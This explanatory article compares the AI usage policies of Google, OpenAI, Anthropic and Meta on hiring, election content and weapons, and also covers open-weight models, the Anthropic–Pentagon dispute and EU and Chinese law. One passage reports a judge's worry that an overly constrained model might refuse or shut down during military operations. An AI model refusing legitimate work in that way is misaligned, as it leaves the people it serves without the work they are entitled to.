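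Two weeks later, on 28 October, Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon and again limited access to vetted defenders, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). KIberblick noted that Google promised developers, businesses and consumers access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

### Models that run on the user's own machine

All of this monitoring depends on prompts passing through Google's computers. Prompts to an open-weight model don't have to, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers.

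Google's main open-weight family is Gemma. The first versions, from 2024, came with the Gemma Terms of Use and a separate list of prohibited uses, which developers had to impose on anyone they gave the model to. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of prohibited uses, so the rules depend on the version of Gemma.

Someone who writes phishing emails with Gemma 4 on a laptop may be committing a crime, but is not breaking the model's licence. If the same person rents Google's cloud servers to run the model, Google's cloud Acceptable Use Policy also applies, and Google can close the account. The person can then copy the model's files to another company's servers and continue using it there.

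Google's downloadable medical models come with their own use rules. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a collection of models on which developers can build health software. Google last modified it on 14 November 2024, a month before it rewrote the general policy, and much of the text closely follows the 2023 version of that policy. It still bans content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people", a line Google dropped from the general policy. It has no general exceptions clause, only the old exception for some sexual content. It also bans defamation and practising medicine or another profession without a licence.

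The health policy also keeps the old ban on automated decisions, which is the most awkward rule for a health model. A clinic would break it by downloading one of the models, adapting it to its own X-rays and using it to automatically tell patients that they need no further appointment. If the clinic did the same with Gemini under the general policy, it could comply by adding human supervision. The health policy doesn't mention supervision, so the clinic would have to argue, like the lender under the 2023 text, that a doctor really makes each decision.

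The policy still applies if the clinic adapts the model, because it also covers "Model Derivatives". The clinic also must not allow others to use the model for a prohibited purpose. If it gives its adapted version to a start-up, it is responsible for not permitting misuse there, although it may be no better able to see what happens on the start-up's computers than Google is to see what happens on the clinic's.

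Google would have trouble finding out what the clinic is doing, because it has no prompts to scan or account activity to examine. It would depend on a patient's complaint, a former employee or an article in which the clinic described its own system. It could then demand that the clinic stop, and sue for breach of contract if the clinic refused. A court might order the clinic to stop using the model, but Google can't remotely disable a copy on someone else's server. If the start-up never agreed to Google's terms, Google would find it harder to make a claim against it.

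Such rules probably influence clinics more than criminals. A clinic has a reputation to protect and usually has a lawyer, who may well read the policy before the clinic installs the model. Someone who downloads a model to run scams has already decided to break the criminal law and is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. That weakens the case for use rules on a general-purpose model like Gemma, where the main worry is deliberate misuse. The case is stronger for medical models, because their most likely misuse is a well-meaning clinic trusting them too much.

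However, even a careful clinic may miss a change to the rules. Google reserves the right to update the health policy, but a model on the clinic's own server works the same way after an update, and the clinic has to check Google's website to learn of the change.

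## How the policy compares with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Google has left its Prohibited Use Policy unchanged since December 2024, while two of its main competitors revised theirs in November 2026. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

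Meta has several policies. Each generation of Llama, its family of downloadable models, has its own, such as the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Companies that use Meta's models through its API accept a separate Model API Acceptable Use Policy as part of the API terms, which ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026. The comparison below uses the Llama policies.

| Use | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama) |
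|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically rejecting a job applicant | Ban without human supervision | Ban without human review | Qualified person must review first; applicant must be told about the AI | Ban on discrimination, no review rule |
| Honest campaign leaflet | No ban | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Designing a weapon | No specific rule | Ban, with exceptions by approval | Ban, with possible exceptions in government contracts | Ban |

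### Rejecting a job applicant

Suppose a retailer uses an AI model to rank 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs and reject all but 50. Google forbids this without human supervision, which it doesn't define. OpenAI requires "human review" of automated steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or "other consequential interests", and it lists employment among the sensitive areas. The lender discussed earlier might have argued to Google that a refusal affects nobody's rights, but OpenAI's wording rules out that argument. Like Google, though, OpenAI doesn't explain how thorough the review has to be.

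Anthropic's policy is much more specific. Someone with the training or experience to evaluate the ranking must "meaningfully review" it before the retailer acts on it. That person must have the authority to change the result and remains responsible for it. The retailer must also tell applicants clearly that it used AI. A manager who checks a sample of rejections after the letters have gone out might satisfy Google's rule but would break Anthropic's.

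Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. A recruitment agency that ranked applicants for the retailer could have argued that its ranking was exempt because it went only to another business. The current rules close this possible loophole by covering anyone who uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to make such a recommendation. They still do not cover decisions made by fixed rules that leave the model no judgement, so the retailer may let Claude reject every applicant who lacks a forklift licence.

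Meta's Llama policies ban discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, but do not require anyone to review a decision. If the ranking is lawful and fair, the retailer can send out 1,950 rejections without anyone reviewing them.

As written, Anthropic's rule protects applicants best, and it gives the retailer's lawyer a definite requirement to follow. But Anthropic would find it no easier than Google to tell whether anyone had read the applications. The disclosure rule helps a little, because applicants who know that AI was used can ask who reviewed its decision.

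### Campaigning in an election

OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, so a candidate for a town council can't use ChatGPT to write a leaflet that accurately describes her plans for the bus service. She may use Gemini, Claude or Llama.

In 2024, Klyman found that nine of the 30 developers he studied banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying. The nine included OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Amazon or Meta. In 2025, Anthropic replaced its blanket ban with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*.

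Anthropic's policy clearly forbids a false claim in the candidate's leaflet that her opponent has a drink-driving conviction, because it bans false information about candidates. Google's election rule covers misleading claims "related to governmental or democratic processes", which fits a false polling date better than a false claim about a conviction. Google would probably have to rely on its general ban on "deceptive actions".

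Anthropic is also stricter about honest mistakes. Google's election rule applies only if the user means to deceive, while Anthropic's ban on generating or spreading false political information doesn't mention intent. A candidate who spread a wrong figure about her opponent's expenses, believing it was right, would therefore break Anthropic's rule, read literally, but not Google's. Anthropic also bans mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin, even if everything in them is true.

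OpenAI's ban has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether a leaflet is true. But it excludes honest candidates, and those who can't afford a copywriter lose the most. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a residents' association might make almost the same request about buses without campaigning for anyone.

### Weapons and military work

Google's list doesn't mention weapons or military use. The closest prohibitions cover content that facilitates violence, illegal activities or the tracking of people without their consent. A licensed arms manufacturer that asks Gemini to improve a missile's guidance software may be acting lawfully, and it is unclear whether Google would regard the work as facilitating violence. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for building weapons, but they apply to the model's responses rather than to users' conduct.

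Google used to make a clearer commitment in its AI Principles, a public statement of how it intends to develop AI. Until February 2025, the principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Removing the list did not change the Prohibited Use Policy, because the principles applied to Google's own conduct and not to Gemini's users. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Readers cannot tell from the Prohibited Use Policy what Google's contract allows.

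OpenAI bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones. National security, intelligence and law enforcement work requires its approval. In November 2026 it added its existing principles for such work to the policy, as it explains in *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Approved customers must preserve human judgement over the use of force and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance. According to Klyman, OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make it easier to partner with armed forces.

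Anthropic's ban is the most detailed. It covers designing and testing weapons, software for targeting and fire control, mounting weapons on drones, and battlefield management. But Anthropic does not exclude any industry as such, so an army could apparently use Claude to manage its payroll. OpenAI might require the army to get approval first, depending on whether payroll counts as a national security purpose.

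Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military and warfare uses, but in November 2024 Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. The policy alone was therefore a misleading guide to who could use the model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow the companies to agree to different rules with particular customers. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, sometimes with written terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. Google's policy doesn't mention government contracts, but its exceptions clause is broad enough to cover them.

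Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. In March 2026, after months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

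The courts have disagreed about it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. The Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

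On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations.

Katsas's concern is partly about the model, and a usage policy cannot by itself make a model shut down. An operation would fail if Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse the task, or if Anthropic cut off the military's access for breaking the contract. A contract could address the risk of a cutoff by allowing penalties but not sudden suspension. It would not address refusals unless Anthropic also supplied a model that refused less.

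Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

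For customers of this size, the contract matters much more than the public policy. Anthropic already banned weapons-related content in 2024, but the reported dispute concerned only two uses. This suggests the negotiations were about how far to depart from the policy, though the policy may well have shaped Anthropic's position. A small drone company lacks that bargaining power and has to accept the published rules. Klyman warned that private terms can mislead the public and regulators about what a developer allows. He was writing about models published without use rules, but the same problem arises when a contract relaxes a published ban.

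### Why a longer list is not a stronger policy

Klyman's 2024 study is still useful for comparing the policies, although the developers have since rewritten several of them. He went through the 30 policies line by line and listed every distinct prohibited use, which gave him his 127 categories. He then checked each policy against the full list and marked a category as present only if the policy used nearly identical language. He counted a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" once, as spam. Klyman published the study before he joined Google.

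Anthropic's policy had 69 of the categories, OpenAI's 46 and Meta's 44. Developers that kept their models' parameters private had an average of 20. Google's policy had fewer than OpenAI's, though Klyman included Google in a group of developers with especially long lists.

These counts measure how much a developer spelled out, not how much it prohibited. All 30 developers banned content that breaks the law, but one that also listed fraud, drug dealing and prostitution would score higher than one that didn't, even though the general ban already covers those things wherever they are illegal. More than 40 of the 127 categories concerned potentially illegal content, so this could affect the totals considerably. A broad rule can also add very little to the count. Google's 2023 ban on "unfair or adverse impacts on people" was perhaps its broadest, but deleting it would barely have changed Google's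 total.

A developer can also publish a long list of prohibited uses without being able to enforce it. Developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5 categories, more than other developers, even though they usually cannot see how people use their models. Klyman suggested that this might be one reason for their longer lists, along with their use of standard licences. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 gives an email address for reporting violations, but someone has to notice the misuse to report it.

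The counts don't measure enforcement either. Klyman noted that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement action under its policy. By 2026 Google was disabling hackers' accounts under prohibitions on malware and phishing that had been in place since 2023.

### Usage policies as a form of governance

The main argument for usage policies is that companies can change them quickly. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 entries since February 2021. OpenAI published the latest revision on 21 October 2026, and it took effect 30 days later, much faster than most legislatures could act. A policy also applies across borders and can cover people who have never dealt with the developer. Anthropic's policy, for example, covers the end users of other companies' products that contain Claude.

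A policy also gives the company a contractual basis for cutting off users without proving a crime. This matters for conduct that is harmful but lawful in some countries, such as running a network of fake reviewers. Klyman doubted that such policies would greatly change how ordinary individuals behave, but the policies can affect individuals indirectly because developers use them when training models. OpenAI, for instance, reduced the erotic material in GPT-4's training data partly because its policy prohibited such content.

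Critics object that the same company writes the rules, decides who has broken them and hears appeals. Klyman argued that developers choose their restrictions largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, and that users have no say. Some rules also protect developers from competition. In 2024, 16 of the 30 developers prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service.

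OpenAI's latest revision includes a similar, detailed restriction. Customers may not use its models to write, label or select training material for a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's. OpenAI's reason is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That danger is real, but the rule doesn't match it very well. It prohibits a competitor with excellent safeguards from using OpenAI's models this way, but allows a company to train a model with no safeguards as long as it isn't meant to replace OpenAI's.

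Developers can reply that any business sets terms for its customers, who are free to go elsewhere. This argument works for the council candidate, who can use Gemini if OpenAI turns her away. It works less well if all the leading developers ban the same thing, or if a customer has built its software around one model. The freedom to go elsewhere also helps people with bad intentions, who can look for the developer with the weakest rules.

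Different rules also make enforcement harder for cloud companies that sell several developers' models. Klyman compared Anthropic's policy with those of other developers whose models Amazon sold, and found that it agreed with each on fewer than 60% of the categories. Google Cloud has a similar problem, since it sells models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside its own.

Another objection is that usage policies shift responsibility from developers to users. Meta's Llama licences even require users to cover Meta's losses if someone sues over what they did with the model. Holding the retailer responsible for its hiring decisions seems fair, because it knows how it uses the ranking and can hire someone to check it. The case for holding users responsible is much weaker when a person in crisis asks a chatbot about ways to harm themselves. That person may technically be violating the policy, but the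 developer is far better placed to prevent the harm. It can train the model to respond with help and choose not to punish the user, although Google's policy doesn't commit the company to this.

Strict rules can also deter researchers. Klyman cited a study which found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement. OpenAI now bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its permission. Developers can reasonably argue that, without such bans, an attacker could claim to be doing research. Anthropic runs programmes through which security and biology researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, much as Google does with Fairwind. However, the company then decides who may test its products, and it may be least willing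 to admit its best critics.

Klyman also worried that the policies prohibit useful work. For example, a charity that gives drug users safety advice might break a ban on content about illegal substances. After the study, Google added a general exceptions clause that lets it permit such work at its discretion.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to include any acceptable use policy for those models in the documentation they prepare for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build the models into their own systems. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers meet this requirement. Its model documentation form has a field for a link to the policy, a copy of it, or a statement that there is none. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

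A developer can therefore meet the disclosure requirement with a weak policy, or with none. Klyman found that neither the Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government required developers to enforce their policies or to ban any particular use. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. A developer that relied on account suspensions to do this might have to show that they worked, but it would not have to enforce every line of its policy. For example, it could ignore students who pass off AI-generated essays as their own and still meet this requirement.

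China goes further, with interim measures from July 2023 that require providers of generative AI services to warn users who break the law, limit what they can do or suspend their service. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit. Some, such as "false and harmful information", resemble rules in Western policies, but the list also includes subverting state power. Baidu and DeepSeek have adopted similar language in their own policies. A legal duty to enforce would address the complaint that companies can ignore their own rules, but if the government decides what those rules must forbid, it can use them to suppress criticism.
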